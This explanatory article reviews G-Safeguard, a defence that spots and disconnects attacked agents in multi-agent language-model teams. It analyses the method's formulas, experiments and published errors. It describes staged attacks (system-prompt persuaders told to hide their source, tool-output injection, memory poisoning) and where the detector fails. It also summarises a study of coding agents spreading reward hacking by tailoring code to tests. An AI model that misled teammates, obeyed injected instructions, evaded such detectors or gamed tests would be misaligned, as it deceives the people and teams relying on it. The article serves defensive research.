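# G-Safeguard: detecting and isolating attacked agents in multi-agent systems of language models

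## How an attack spreads through a team of AI agents

G-Safeguard is a defence for teams of AI agents, which are programs built on language models that work together by sending each other messages. It reads the messages, identifies the agents that an adversary controls, and cuts the links by which those agents reach the others. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *G-Safeguard*, which appeared as a preprint in February and was published in July at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in Vienna. The eight authors come from four Chinese universities. They claim that the method recovers over 40% of performance under one type of attack, that it works with many language models and large teams, and that developers can add it to existing agent frameworks.

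### The team as a graph

Wang and colleagues define a multi-agent system as a graph whose nodes are agents. Each agent has a base language model, a role, a memory that holds earlier exchanges and outside knowledge, and tools such as a web search engine or a document reader. An edge from one agent to another means that the first agent's output goes into the second agent's prompt.

The topology is the pattern of edges between agents. In a chain, each agent writes to the next. A tree branches out from a root, and a star connects the other agents through a central hub. In a complete graph, every agent reads every other, and in a random graph, the links are chosen at random. The topology determines which paths an error can take. In a chain of eight agents, a false claim from one end has to pass through six others to reach the far end, while in a complete graph it reaches every other agent in one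 step.

The agents work in rounds. Each agent first answers the user's question alone, and this answer is called R0 in the experiments. In each later round, every agent receives its system prompt (its standing instructions), the question and its neighbours' answers, then answers again, so R3 is its answer after three exchanges. The system then produces a single final answer, which may be the majority vote, a summary by another agent, or the output of the last agent to answer.

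G-Safeguard analyses such a conversation automatically with two standard tools, embeddings and a graph neural network. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. A graph neural network takes a graph whose nodes each have such a list and updates each node's list by mixing in its neighbours' lists. After one pass, a node's list reflects its direct neighbours, and after two passes, their neighbours as well. A last step converts each list into the probability that the node's agent is under attack. The network can run on a graph of any size or shape because it uses the same mixing rule for every node.

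### Three attacks and how the experiments stage them

An adversary can get at an agent through its system prompt, its tools or its memory. Wang and colleagues stage one attack on each.

Prompt injection usually means placing an instruction in text that a model will read, such as a web page or an email. In their prompt injection experiments, Wang and colleagues instead wrote the attack directly into the system prompts of some agents. They took questions from three public test sets, CSQA (common-sense multiple choice), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics). On CSQA and MMLU, the attacker receives an answer with the assurance that it "is definitely right", and is told to find reasons for it, persuade the other agents and not reveal where it came from. On GSM8K, the attacker is simply told to contradict the others, even when they are correct. The normal agents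 are told to collaborate, but not that a teammate may be hostile. The experiments therefore test persuasion by a member of the team, and provide little evidence about instructions hidden in documents.

For the tool attack, Wang and colleagues used InjecAgent, a collection of cases in which the text returned by a tool contains a hostile instruction. They kept only the cases that had failed against GPT-4o-mini. One agent receives the tool's output, along with a system prompt stating that it is an attacker and must extract the hidden instruction and pass it on. Because this agent is assigned to attack rather than tricked into it, the experiment tests whether its teammates will obey an instruction from a colleague.

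Memory poisoning plants false passages in the context one agent uses to answer. Following its prompt, the agent answers from the passages it has and then tries to convince the other agents, so it can spread false information without being instructed to deceive.

The three attacks are therefore more alike than their names suggest, since in each one the experimenters' own system prompt directs the compromised agent to influence its teammates. They differ in the material the agent passes on. This similarity also matters for later work, because *INFA-Guard* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) and *PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) both test rival defences against the same three families of attack.

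### Attacked agents, infected agents and the attack success rate

The adversary controls an attacked agent directly, whereas an infected agent has been misled only by messages from other agents. *NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a conversation that shows the difference. Six agents, two of them attackers, debate whether the first law of thermodynamics states that energy cannot be created or destroyed. Agent 0, an attacker, answers "false", arguing that the sentence leaves out the transformation of energy. Agent 2, a normal agent, correctly answers "true" at first. By the fourth round it has switched to "false", citing the other agents' points about transformation, and it is still repeating that argument to the team in the tenth.

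Zhou and colleagues define an agent as infected in a given round if it is outside the attacked set, answered correctly at the start and now answers wrongly. Wang and colleagues are less precise. In their formal account, the attacked set grows from round to round as harmful messages spread, so it would include infected agents. Zhou and colleagues, however, read G-Safeguard as concerned only with the original attackers.

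Infected agents keep spreading an error after its source stops sending messages. Zhou and colleagues released attackers into a team for one round, then compared a defence that treated only the attackers with one that also treated infected agents. When infected agents were left untreated, the attack success rate after three rounds was 11% higher under the memory attack and 30% higher under the tool attack.

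The main measure in this literature is the attack success rate (ASR), which Wang and colleagues define as the proportion of agents that show malicious or incorrect behaviour, so lower is better. The name is misleading because an agent that gets a hard question wrong unaided counts as much as one that an attacker has talked out of the right answer. With GPT-4o-mini agents in a chain, ASR on CSQA is already 29% at R0, before any agent has read a message. Ordinary error is the likely reason, as normal GPT-4o-mini agents in NetSafe also got about 36% of their CSQA questions wrong on the first attempt. In the tool attack on a chain, ASR at R0 is 3% for GPT-4o-mini and 50% for Llama-3.1-70B; Wang and colleagues had screened the cases on the first model but not the second. The rise from R0 to R3 is therefore a better guide to spread than the level at R3. ASR also counts agents rather than outcomes,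 so a team that votes can still return the right answer when a third of its members are wrong.

### Which teams spread errors most

NetSafe supplied much of the motivation for G-Safeguard, and five of its nine authors also worked on G-Safeguard. Yu and colleagues made one of six GPT-4o-mini agents an attacker and had the team discuss 153 factual statements, along with common-sense and mathematics questions, for ten turns. They scored only the five normal agents. Their main finding is that densely connected teams spread misinformation more. In the star network, for example, accuracy on the factual statements fell from 95.0% to 66.8%, a relative drop of 29.7%.

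The full results show a less clear pattern. The last column of the table below gives the attacker's eigenvector centrality, a score that is high for an agent with many links to other well-linked agents.

| Topology | Facts, turn 1 (%) | Facts, turn 10 (%) | Common sense, turn 10 (%) | Mathematics, turn 10 (%) | Attacker's centrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 93.5 | 84.2 | 65.4 | 83.7 | 0.232 |
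| Complete graph | 94.1 | 80.4 | 58.3 | 85.8 | 0.408 |
| Cycle | 93.9 | 78.2 | 61.4 | 83.9 | 0.408 |
| Binary tree | 93.9 | 75.0 | 57.5 | 83.0 | 0.512 |
| Star | 95.0 | 66.8 | 53.5 | 84.8 | 0.544 |

Density alone does not explain the results, since the complete graph ranked second in accuracy on facts and first on mathematics. The attacker's position fits the figures better. On facts and common sense, accuracy falls as the attacker's centrality rises, with a rank correlation of −0.90 for both, whereas the correlations with the graph's overall connectedness are only −0.20 and −0.40. The centrality scores match an attacker at the end of the chain and at the hub of the star, so the difference between those two topologies partly reflects where the attacker was placed. Five topologies are too few to settle the matter, and the pattern disappears on mathematics. Still, the data support G-Safeguard's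 premise that who can write to whom affects how far an error travels better than they support a rule that sparse teams are safe.

Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*. They compared 13 arrangements of agents on browser, desktop and coding tasks and found no design that was consistently safer. In the browser tests, a single GPT-4o agent completed 10% of the harmful tasks. A star in which a coordinator directed one executor completed 5%, and a star with four specialists completed 31%, so the division of labour mattered even when the topology was the same. The attacker in these tests is a malicious user giving the team its orders, not a corrupted agent, so the results are limited evidence about how infection spreads between agents.

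### Spread without an attacker

Bad behavior can also spread through a team that nobody has attacked. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents problems with one faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions forbade tailoring the code to the tests, a form of cheating known as reward hacking. Agents running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna broke this rule 7% of the time when working alone.

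Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 with a shared file of everyone's submissions, but did not plant a cheat. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% cheated. A follow-up experiment traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Once a teammate's cheat appeared in the file marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

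Most of Vaid's other experiments started from a planted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours, one planted cheater set off a rise in cheating from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when the same networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in any condition. For the models that did copy, the teams with no planted cheat are a difficult case for any defence that looks for agents under hostile control, because those teams contain none.

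### Why a filter on single agents is not enough

The usual safeguard for a language model is a filter on its inputs and outputs. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) at Meta built a well-known one, *Llama Guard*, a language model that labels a prompt or reply as safe or unsafe under six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. Hagag and colleagues observe that most research on defences still focuses on input and output filtering designed for single agents.

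None of the six headings covers a confident false argument about thermodynamics, and the material they do cover barely spread in NetSafe. When Yu and colleagues surrounded one normal agent with five that they had jailbroken into producing harmful text, the attackers' toxicity score averaged 0.920 and the normal agent's stayed at 0.097. The models' own safety training was enough to resist crude content but did not stop plausible errors from spreading.

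An operator could add false statements to the categories Llama Guard checks for, but the filter would then need the right answer, which the team was assembled to find. Even a filter that caught every wrong answer could not trace an attack to its source by checking messages or agents individually, a problem Yan and colleagues also raise. By the tenth round of the thermodynamics debate, Agent 0 and Agent 2 give the same verdict for the same reason, so a filter that checked them separately would flag both. To see that Agent 2 changed its answer after reading the attackers' arguments, an operator would need the links between the agents and the order of their messages.

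## How G-Safeguard finds and cuts off attacked agents

At the end of each round, G-Safeguard represents the conversation so far as a graph, estimates the probability that each agent is under attack, and removes suspected agents' outgoing links. The agents use the remaining links to communicate in the next round. The detector is a neural network separate from the agents' language models, and it added no language-model tokens in a comparison by Zhou and colleagues.

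### Recording the conversation

Wang and colleagues call their record of the conversation a multi-agent utterance graph, in which both the agents and the links between them have embeddings. For agent *i* at the end of round *t*, the node embedding is

$$h_i^{(t)} = T\big(R_i^{(t)},\; R_i^{(1)} \cup \dots \cup R_i^{(t-1)}\big)$$

where $R_i^{(t)}$ is the text the agent produced in round *t*, the union collects its texts from earlier rounds, and $T$ is the embedding model, whose lists have $D$ numbers. Wang and colleagues suggest MiniLM for this job and used Sentence-BERT in their experiments. Both are general-purpose models.

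The edge embedding covers everything agent *i* has sent to agent *j*:

$$e_{ij}^{(t)} = F\big(\big[T(R_{i\to j}^{(1)}),\, \dots,\, T(R_{i\to j}^{(m)})\big]\big)$$

Here $R_{i\to j}^{(1)}$ is the first message on the link, $m$ is the number of messages so far, and $F$ merges their $m$ embeddings into a single list of $D$ numbers. $m$ can be smaller than the number of rounds because some frameworks open and close links during the task. $F$ has learned parameters and is permutation-invariant, meaning that the order of the messages doesn't affect the result. The simplest function with this property is an average.

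Such a function works however many rounds a link has lasted, but it discards the order of the messages. An agent that wrote "true" and then "false" gets the same edge embedding as one that wrote "false" and then "true". In the thermodynamics debate described earlier, that order was the evidence that Agent 2 had been persuaded. Some information about the order may remain, since the node formula lists the latest answer separately from the earlier ones and the detector runs again every round. But neither formula directly records a change of mind. Zhou and colleagues added such a record in INFA-Guard, whose detector receives each agent's current embedding, its difference from the previous round's, and the average over all rounds.

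In the basic set-up, the edge embeddings also add little information to the node embeddings, because an agent sends the same answer to all its neighbours and its node embedding already covers that answer. Edge embeddings add more when an agent sends different messages to different neighbours, or when a link was open for only part of the conversation.

### Scoring each agent

Detection is then a node classification problem: given the graph, label each node as attacked or not. A graph neural network with $L$ layers updates every agent's list of numbers, once per layer:

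$$h_i^{(t,l)} = \mathrm{COMB}\Big(h_i^{(t,l-1)},\; \mathrm{AGGR}\big\{\psi\big(h_j^{(t,l-1)}, e_{ij}^{(t)}\big) : C_j \in N_{\mathrm{in}}^{(t)}(C_i)\big\}\Big)$$

$C_i$ is agent *i*, and $N_{\mathrm{in}}^{(t)}(C_i)$ is the set of agents that send it messages in round *t*. The list $h_i^{(t,l)}$ describes agent *i* after layer *l* and starts out as the node embedding. For each sender *j*, the function $\psi$ blends the sender's list with the embedding of the link between them. AGGR pools the results over all senders, and COMB merges the pool with the agent's own list. (By the earlier definition, $e_{ij}$ holds messages from *i* to *j*, while the neighbours here write to *i*, so the formula presumably means the messages that agent *i* received.)

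For $\psi$, Wang and colleagues follow Chen and Chen (2021), in *Edge-Featured Graph Attention Network*, who designed a network that decides how much attention to pay to each neighbour. The weight that node *i* gives to neighbour *j* is

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{LeakyReLU}(a^{\top}[h_i \,\|\, h_j \,\|\, e_{ij}])\big)}{\sum_{k \in N_i} \exp\big(\mathrm{LeakyReLU}(a^{\top}[h_i \,\|\, h_k \,\|\, e_{ik}])\big)}$$

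The sign $\|$ joins lists end to end, and $a$ is a learned list of weights that reduces the joined list to one number. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones. $N_i$ contains the node and its neighbours, and dividing by the sum over $N_i$ makes the weights add up to one. Applying another nonlinear function to the weighted sum of the lists of the nodes in $N_i$ gives the node's new list.

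The weight therefore depends on both nodes and on what passed between them. Chen and Chen tested this on data derived from a bank's records, where each node was a customer and each edge held the number and total value of recent transactions. A customer with an ordinary profile may still stand out because of the transfers they make. G-Safeguard is based on the hope that an attacked agent similarly stands out because of its exchanges with the rest of the team.

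After the last layer, the detector converts each list into a probability:

$$p\big(C_i \in V_{\mathrm{atk}}^{(t)} \,\big|\, h_i^{(t,L)}\big) = \sigma\big(f_\theta(h_i^{(t,L)})\big)$$

$V_{\mathrm{atk}}^{(t)}$ is the set of attacked agents at round *t*. The function $f_\theta$, with learned parameters $\theta$, reduces the list to a single score. The sigmoid $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ then maps that score to a value between 0 and 1, with a score of 0 mapped to 0.5.

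G-Safeguard needs a threshold to turn probabilities into a list of suspects. Wang and colleagues do not give the threshold or the number of layers in the paper, so anyone rebuilding the method from the description has to choose both. Lowering the threshold lets fewer attackers through but silences more innocent agents. *SAIGuard* (2026), a later defence, sets its threshold by the three-sigma rule, a common statistical convention for treating a value as abnormal.

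### Removing the links

G-Safeguard removes the outgoing links of every flagged agent before the next round:

$$E^{(t+1)} \leftarrow E^{(t+1)} \setminus \bigcup_{C_i \in \tilde V_{\mathrm{atk}}^{(t)}} \{e_{ij} : C_j \in V\}$$

$E^{(t+1)}$ is the set of links planned for the next round, $V$ is the set of all agents, $\tilde V_{\mathrm{atk}}^{(t)}$ is the set of agents the detector flagged (the tilde distinguishes it from the set of agents actually attacked), and the backslash means "without".

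A flagged agent can still read other agents' messages, so an agent that was flagged by mistake or was merely misled may still correct itself, though its teammates will not see the correction. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes its pruning as bidirectional, meaning that it also cuts a suspect's incoming links. However, its formula removes only the links on which the suspect is the sender, as G-Safeguard does.

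After pruning, a suspect's output still counts toward the team's final answer, because the formula that Wang and colleagues give for that answer uses the outputs of all the agents. A team that decides by majority would therefore count the attacker's vote unless its operator excluded flagged agents separately. Wang and colleagues mention other remedies that an operator could add, such as running a suspect's output through a commercial content filter or warning the user.

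### A worked example

In this example, five agents form a chain in which agent 1 writes to agent 2, agent 2 to agent 3, and so on. The correct answer to their question is "true", but agent 2 is under attack and argues for "false". All the numbers below are invented, and a simple rule replaces the trained network.

The agents first answer alone, and everyone except agent 2 answers "true". They then exchange messages once. Agent 3 reads agent 2's argument, switches to "false" and repeats the argument in the same words. Agent 4 has so far read only agent 3's original answer and stays with "true".

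Suppose the detector now runs for the first time, using two numbers per agent. The number *s* measures how insistently the agent argues, from 0 to 1. The number *d* is 1 if the agent's latest answer differs from that of the agent writing to it, and 0 otherwise. The sigmoid converts the score, $3d + 5s - 5.5$, to a probability, and the threshold is 0.5.

| Agent | Latest answer | Insistence *s* | Disagreement *d* | Score | Probability | Flagged |
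|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | 0.2 | 0 (no sender) | −4.5 | 0.01 | no |
| 2 (attacked) | false | 0.9 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.88 | yes |
| 3 (infected) | false | 0.9 | 0 | −1.0 | 0.27 | no |
| 4 | true | 0.2 | 1 | −1.5 | 0.18 | no |
| 5 | true | 0.2 | 0 | −4.5 | 0.01 | no |

Agents 2 and 3 have written the same text, so a filter on single messages would flag both or neither. In the graph, agent 2 contradicts the only agent it hears from, which suggests that the error began with agent 2, while agent 3 agrees with its source and seems to have repeated the error. Agent 4 also contradicts its source, but agent 4 is right, so disagreement alone would be a poor guide and the detector needs both the text and the links.

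G-Safeguard now removes the link from agent 2 to agent 3. Agent 2 still reads agent 1 but can no longer write to anyone. Agent 3 still holds the false answer and still writes to agent 4, so in the next exchange it may mislead agent 4, which may then mislead agent 5. The cut also splits the team, because agent 1's correct answer could reach the others only through agent 2. In a star with the attacker at the tip of one arm, the team would lose only the attacker's own contribution. An attacker at the hub is the worst case, because removing its outgoing links leaves the other agents with no messages to read.

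Timing makes a large difference. If the detector had run on the first answers, before any other agent read them, agent 2 would have had the same score of 2.0, and G-Safeguard would have cut it off before agent 3 saw the false argument.

The attacker's place in the chain also matters. If agent 1 were the attacker, it would have no sender to contradict, so *d* would be 0. With *s* = 0.9, its probability would be 0.27. Agent 2 would have the same probability once misled, and both would escape detection. This weakness does not depend on the invented numbers, because the published formula gathers information only from agents that write to the one being examined. For the first agent in a one-way chain, the detector can therefore use only that agent's text, however many layers the detector has. An implementation could avoid the problem by treating links as two-way. Chen and Chen did this with the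 directed links in their trading data because their network was built for undirected links.

### Training, and the question of who counts as attacked

The detector learns from conversations in which someone has marked the attacked agents. For the prompt attacks, Wang and colleagues generated teams in which between 20% and 100% of the possible links existed, combined them with test questions and drew 800 of these combinations at random. They assigned some agents to be attackers, ran the conversations and converted the records into graphs. Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss:

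$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_{C_i \sim V,\; t \sim [1,K]}\big[\,y_i \log p_i^{(t)} + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i^{(t)})\,\big]$$

In the loss, $p_i^{(t)}$ is the probability the detector gives in round *t* that agent *i* is attacked, $K$ is the number of rounds, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over agents and rounds, and the label $y_i$ is 1 for an attacked agent and 0 otherwise. The loss is small when the detector gives the correct label a high probability, and it grows steeply as that probability approaches zero. For an attacked agent, the loss is 0.11 when $p_i^{(t)}$ is 0.9 and 2.30 when it is 0.1.

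The labels take no extra work to produce in the laboratory, since the experimenters know which agents they told to attack. Miao and colleagues object that attacks outside the laboratory are sparse and camouflaged, so an operator will struggle to collect labelled examples. Their alternative trains only on normal conversations.

More basically, it is unclear what the label means. In the formal account by Wang and colleagues, the attacked set grows as harmful messages spread. They also write that G-Safeguard "dynamically identifies both attacked or infectious agents". On that reading, agent 3 in the example belongs to the attacked set once it has switched, and the detector should flag it.

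The loss formula instead supports a narrower reading. The label $y_i$ has no round number, so an agent keeps the same label throughout a conversation, and agent 3 cannot start as normal and become attacked later. The training data also fit this reading, because the experimenters assigned the attackers in advance. Zhou and colleagues adopted this reading. *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which rebuilt the detector for a film recommender, similarly describes it as trained to label attackers.

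The choice changes what the network learns. Agent 3 had a probability of 0.27. If its label is 0, the loss is 0.31 and training pushes the probability towards zero, but if its label is 1, the loss is 1.31 and training pushes the probability up. Under the narrower reading, which has the better support, G-Safeguard is trained to leave infected agents connected even when their messages are as misleading as the attacker's.

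### Why the network runs on other teams

An ordinary classifier that processed the whole team at once would take all the agents' embeddings as one long input. If each embedding had 400 numbers, for example, the classifier would have 3,200 inputs for eight agents and 32,000 for eighty, so a network built for the team of eight could not accept data from the team of eighty. What it learned would also be tied to each agent's position in the input, so renumbering the agents could change its classifications.

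The graph network avoids both problems because it applies one rule at every node. In the design by Chen and Chen, the learned parts are the weight list $a$ and the matrices that transform the node and edge embeddings, and their sizes depend only on the length of the embeddings. If the transformed embeddings also have 400 numbers, $a$ has 1,200 entries in a team of any size. A node's attention weights add up to one however many neighbours it has. Changing the topology only changes which lists go into each sum. Wang and colleagues could therefore train the detector on teams of eight agents and run it on teams of 20 to 80 without retraining.

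The network can run on a larger team, but it won't necessarily be accurate there. In a complete graph of eight agents, each node divides its attention among eight lists, including its own, so with equal weights one attacker gets an eighth of the total. Among eighty agents it gets an eightieth, so the network needs to have learned to pick the attacker out. The argument about size also doesn't cover changes in what the agents do or how they write. Hu and colleagues, whose agents represented viewers and films, had to rebuild the graph construction for their system, and they kept the original procedure of collecting labelled data and training on it.

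### What the method cannot prevent

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that G-Safeguard cannot stop an adversary from taking over an agent. It analyses messages, so it can act only after an attacked agent has produced some. They write that some agents have already been compromised by the time it identifies an attacker. It is meant to keep the harm from spreading further, and they leave prevention to future work.

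Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that INFA-Guard, too, must observe at least one round of dialogue before it can identify a threat. They suggest addressing this by making each agent harder to compromise before it communicates. *SAIGuard* attempts a different proactive defence, which simulates the state of the team's communication.

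## What the original experiments found

Wang and colleagues attacked agent teams in the three ways described earlier and recorded how far the damage spread with and without G-Safeguard. The prompt injection questions came from CSQA, MMLU and GSM8K, the tool attacks from InjecAgent, and the memory attacks from a set-up called PoisonRAG. The agents were connected in a chain, a tree, a star or a random graph.

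Each team ran on one of five models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, and DeepSeek-V3. All five date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to how easily an attacker could mislead current models. Four topologies and five models give 20 combinations for each of the five sources of test material. The detector was trained only on conversations among GPT-4o-mini agents, so the results for the other four models also show how well it works on models not used in its training.

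### One result in full

The largest reduction in the attack success rate (ASR) came from DeepSeek-V3 agents in a star, answering CSQA questions under prompt injection. Wang and colleagues give the ASR after every round, in percent:

| | R0 | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without G-Safeguard | 24.68 | 48.43 | 66.25 | 74.37 |
| With G-Safeguard | 25.31 | 28.75 | 29.69 | 29.06 |

Without G-Safeguard, the ASR rose by 49.69 percentage points over three exchanges. The final ASR was 45.31 points lower with G-Safeguard, which means it stopped about nine tenths of the spread. The two runs start from slightly different values because the agents generated new initial answers in each run, before G-Safeguard could act.

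The gap is already wide at R1, which means that G-Safeguard had cut links before the first exchange. It must have identified attackers from the answers that the agents wrote alone. At that stage the detector can compare the answers of linked agents, but it has no history of one agent persuading another. Much of the benefit in this case came from recognising attackers before their influence spread.

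### Prompt injection

Each average below is taken over the 20 combinations of model and topology, using the individual entries in the main results. All figures are ASR in percent, except the last column, which is in percentage points.

| Attack | R0 | R3 without defence | R3 with defence | Mean reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, CSQA | 26.45 | 51.27 | 29.94 | 21.33 |
| Prompt injection, MMLU | 15.64 | 37.42 | 15.44 | 21.98 |
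| Prompt injection, GSM8K | 9.91 | 10.36 | 7.30 | 3.06 |
| Tool attack, InjecAgent | 16.63 | 37.70 | 25.02 | 12.67 |
| Memory attack, PoisonRAG | 9.91 | 31.94 | 16.94 | 15.00 |

Wang and colleagues report nearly the same means for CSQA (21.38), MMLU (22.01) and the tool attack (12.67). Their mean for the memory attack (16.27) is higher because of a misprint discussed below.

On CSQA and MMLU, the defence helped in all 40 combinations. It stopped about 86% of the average rise on CSQA and all of it on MMLU. The abstract's claim of recovering "over 40%" of performance is true only of the best cases. Of the 60 prompt injection combinations, three show a reduction above 40 points, all with DeepSeek-V3 teams in a star or random graph.

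Those teams had the most accuracy to recover. By the third exchange, undefended DeepSeek-V3 agents in a random graph were wrong 76% of the time on CSQA, compared with 44% for GPT-4o. The attacks also made the teams' final answers less accurate. When Wang and colleagues had the agents choose a final answer by majority vote, undefended DeepSeek-V3 and Llama teams in the star and random graphs answered fewer than half of the CSQA questions correctly.

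Wang and colleagues call the chain and tree low-connectivity topologies and the star and random graph high-connectivity ones, although a star of eight agents has seven links, the same number as a chain or a tree. They report a larger average reduction in ASR on CSQA for the star and random graph (24.74 points against 18.01). The reduction is larger because the attack did more harm in those topologies, not because the defence works better there. Without G-Safeguard, the average ASR on CSQA is about 48% in the chain and tree and about 55% in the star and random graph. With G-Safeguard running, it ends between 29% and 31% in all four topologies.

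On GSM8K, the attack itself mostly failed. Undefended ASR rose by less than half a point on average, and in 10 of the 20 combinations it fell, which means that the agents were more accurate after talking to a team that contained attackers. GPT-4o-mini was the only model whose ASR rose in every topology. The attack may have had little effect because an agent can check a calculation step by step, whereas a plausible argument about common sense is harder to refute. The attackers also had no particular wrong answer to defend.

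G-Safeguard still lowered ASR on GSM8K by about 3 points, to below its starting level. Perhaps the remaining agents corrected one another more effectively because they had fewer contradictions to read.

### Tool attacks, where the defence sometimes made things worse

Under the tool attack, G-Safeguard reduced ASR by 12.67 points on average, but results varied widely across the five models. For GPT-4o-mini, whose conversations were used to train the detector, ASR fell by an average of 34.1 points over the four topologies. It fell by 15.7 points for DeepSeek-V3, 13.6 for Llama and 6.7 for GPT-4o, but rose by 6.7 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Without GPT-4o-mini, the mean reduction is 7.3 points. GPT-4o-mini had no such advantage on CSQA, where its average reduction of 19.1 points was close to those of Llama (18.1) and Claude (18.7) and well below that of DeepSeek-V3 (37.0).

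Claude 3.5 Haiku did worse with the defence in all four topologies. The results by round, again in percent, show when the two sets of teams diverged:

| Topology | Without defence, R1 | Without defence, R3 | With defence, R1 | With defence, R3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 20.83 | 20.83 | 23.33 | 29.16 |
| Tree | 24.14 | 25.86 | 20.69 | 29.31 |
| Star | 15.83 | 16.67 | 20.00 | 25.00 |
| Random | 14.17 | 17.50 | 20.83 | 24.16 |

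The hostile instruction affected the undefended teams in the first exchange, and they changed little afterward. In the defended teams, its influence kept growing. Wang and colleagues do not discuss these results, so any explanation is conjecture. The detector may have missed the attacker and silenced agents that were resisting the instruction, which would have left their teammates without a warning. Claude agents may also respond to a hostile instruction in words that a detector trained on GPT-4o-mini misclassifies.

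Chance could also explain the difference. The Claude percentages match counts out of roughly 120 agents, so the chain result would be 35 misled agents instead of 25. That difference is small, especially since agents on the same team influence each other, but it is harder to dismiss as chance when the results differ in the same direction in all four topologies.

DeepSeek-V3 also did worse with the defence in the tree, where its final ASR was 50.87%, compared with 47.37% without the defence. The defended team had the lower ASR after the first two exchanges but not after the third. In the star, the defence held DeepSeek-V3 at 25.00% in every round, while the undefended team reached 67.86%. The attacker's position may explain the difference between the tree and the star, since the detector has less information when few agents write to the attacker. Wang and colleagues do not report where they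 placed the attackers, so this explanation cannot be checked against the results. The only other combination that did worse with the defence was GPT-4o in a random graph, at 4.16% instead of 3.33%, which is probably a difference of one agent.

### Memory attacks and the accuracy of detection

Under the memory attack, the attack success rate fell in every combination, by an average of 28.4 percentage points for Llama and 5.9 for GPT-4o-mini. The drop was smaller for GPT-4o-mini partly because the attack was less effective against it to begin with, with a success rate that never exceeded 19% in undefended teams.

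For this attack, Wang and colleagues also measured how accurately the detector recognised attackers. It sometimes did better on Llama and Claude teams than on the GPT-4o-mini teams it was trained on. Accuracy was lower for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, though most results still exceeded 75%. These results support the claim that the detector transfers between models, at least when the attack stays the same.

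Accurate detection did not always contain the attack. In defended Claude teams, the average attack success rate rose from 11.6% at the start to 32.8% at the end, and G-Safeguard prevented only about a third of the spread. In the chain, the defended team's rate was 18.72% after two exchanges and 38.60% after the third. Infected agents that stayed connected could explain this pattern, but the published figures do not show which agents spread the error.

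The other test of detection used CAMEL, a 2023 framework in which agents converse in assigned roles. Wang and colleagues gave the agents different roles, added attackers and asked CSQA and MMLU questions. The detector recognised attackers with over 80% accuracy on both test sets. Wang and colleagues conclude that G-Safeguard fits into real-world systems and keeps them from collapsing, but for this test they report only detection accuracy, not the ASR before and after pruning. The agents were also answering multiple-choice questions again, so the test varied their roles more than their tasks.

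An accuracy of 75% or 80% is hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues do not define the measure or give the number of attackers per team. If it is the share of attackers that the detector finds, the detector misses one in four or five. If it is the share of all agents that the detector labels correctly, the figure could be much less impressive, because in a team of eight with one attacker, a detector that never flags any agent scores 87.5%.

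### Larger teams

Wang and colleagues also trained the detector on a team of eight agents and tested it on five larger teams. These teams faced prompt injection, and every agent communicated with all the agents it had a link to. The table gives the ASR in percent.

| Agents | R0 without / with defence | R3 without defence | R3 with defence | Reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 / 0 | 25.93 | 0 | 25.93 |
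| 35 | 0 / 0 | 26.66 | 3.04 | 23.62 |
| 50 | 0 / 0 | 23.00 | 3.50 | 19.50 |
| 65 | 9.62 / 6.92 | 50.77 | 11.54 | 39.23 |
| 80 | 0.31 / 0.31 | 22.81 | 2.19 | 20.62 |

The defence prevented most of the attack's spread at every team size, and its results did not get steadily worse as teams grew. This is good evidence that, at least for prompt injection, one attacker does not escape notice among many neighbours. The best-known result, a fall in ASR from 50.77% to 11.54% with 65 agents, is an outlier. Without the defence, the attack raised ASR by about 41 points in that team and by at most 27 in the others. Wang and colleagues do not explain the difference.

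The starting values are also unusual. In three of the teams, no agent was counted as wrong at R0, although the teams contained attackers. ASR therefore seems to count only the agents that are not attackers. These agents must also have found the questions very easy, whereas more than a quarter of first answers in the main CSQA experiments were wrong. Easy questions may make an attacker easier to recognise, because only the attacker argues for a different answer.

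### Errors in the published tables

The tables in the preprint contain several mistakes. The most consequential is in the memory attack results for GPT-4o-mini in a chain, where ASR falls by 8.18 points, from 18.13% to 9.95%. The table lists the reduction as 33.58, the same number as in the neighbouring cell for the tool attack. Wang and colleagues evidently included the wrong figure in their mean reduction of 16.27, which becomes about 15.0 with the correct value.

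Two other printed reductions are off by a point or more. On MMLU with the tree topology, GPT-4o-mini's reduction should be 11.19, not 20.79. On CSQA with the same topology, DeepSeek-V3's should be 34.68, not 35.68. The memory attack results contain two smaller errors, of 0.2 points or less. None of these four errors changes the overall findings.

Some entries in the main table conflict with the results by round in the appendix. For DeepSeek-V3 in a chain under the tool attack, the main table gives 42.67% both with and without the defence. The appendix gives 50.88% with the defence, after 49.12% and 50.00% in the previous two rounds. The appendix figure fits that sequence, while the main table's figure looks like a repeat of the undefended result. If the appendix is right, the defence made the result 8.21 points worse here too, DeepSeek-V3 failed in two topologies instead of one, and the mean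 reduction for tool attacks drops from 12.67 to 12.26 points. In another case, GPT-4o in a star on CSQA, the main table makes the defence look worse than the appendix does, with 29.06% against 24.76%.

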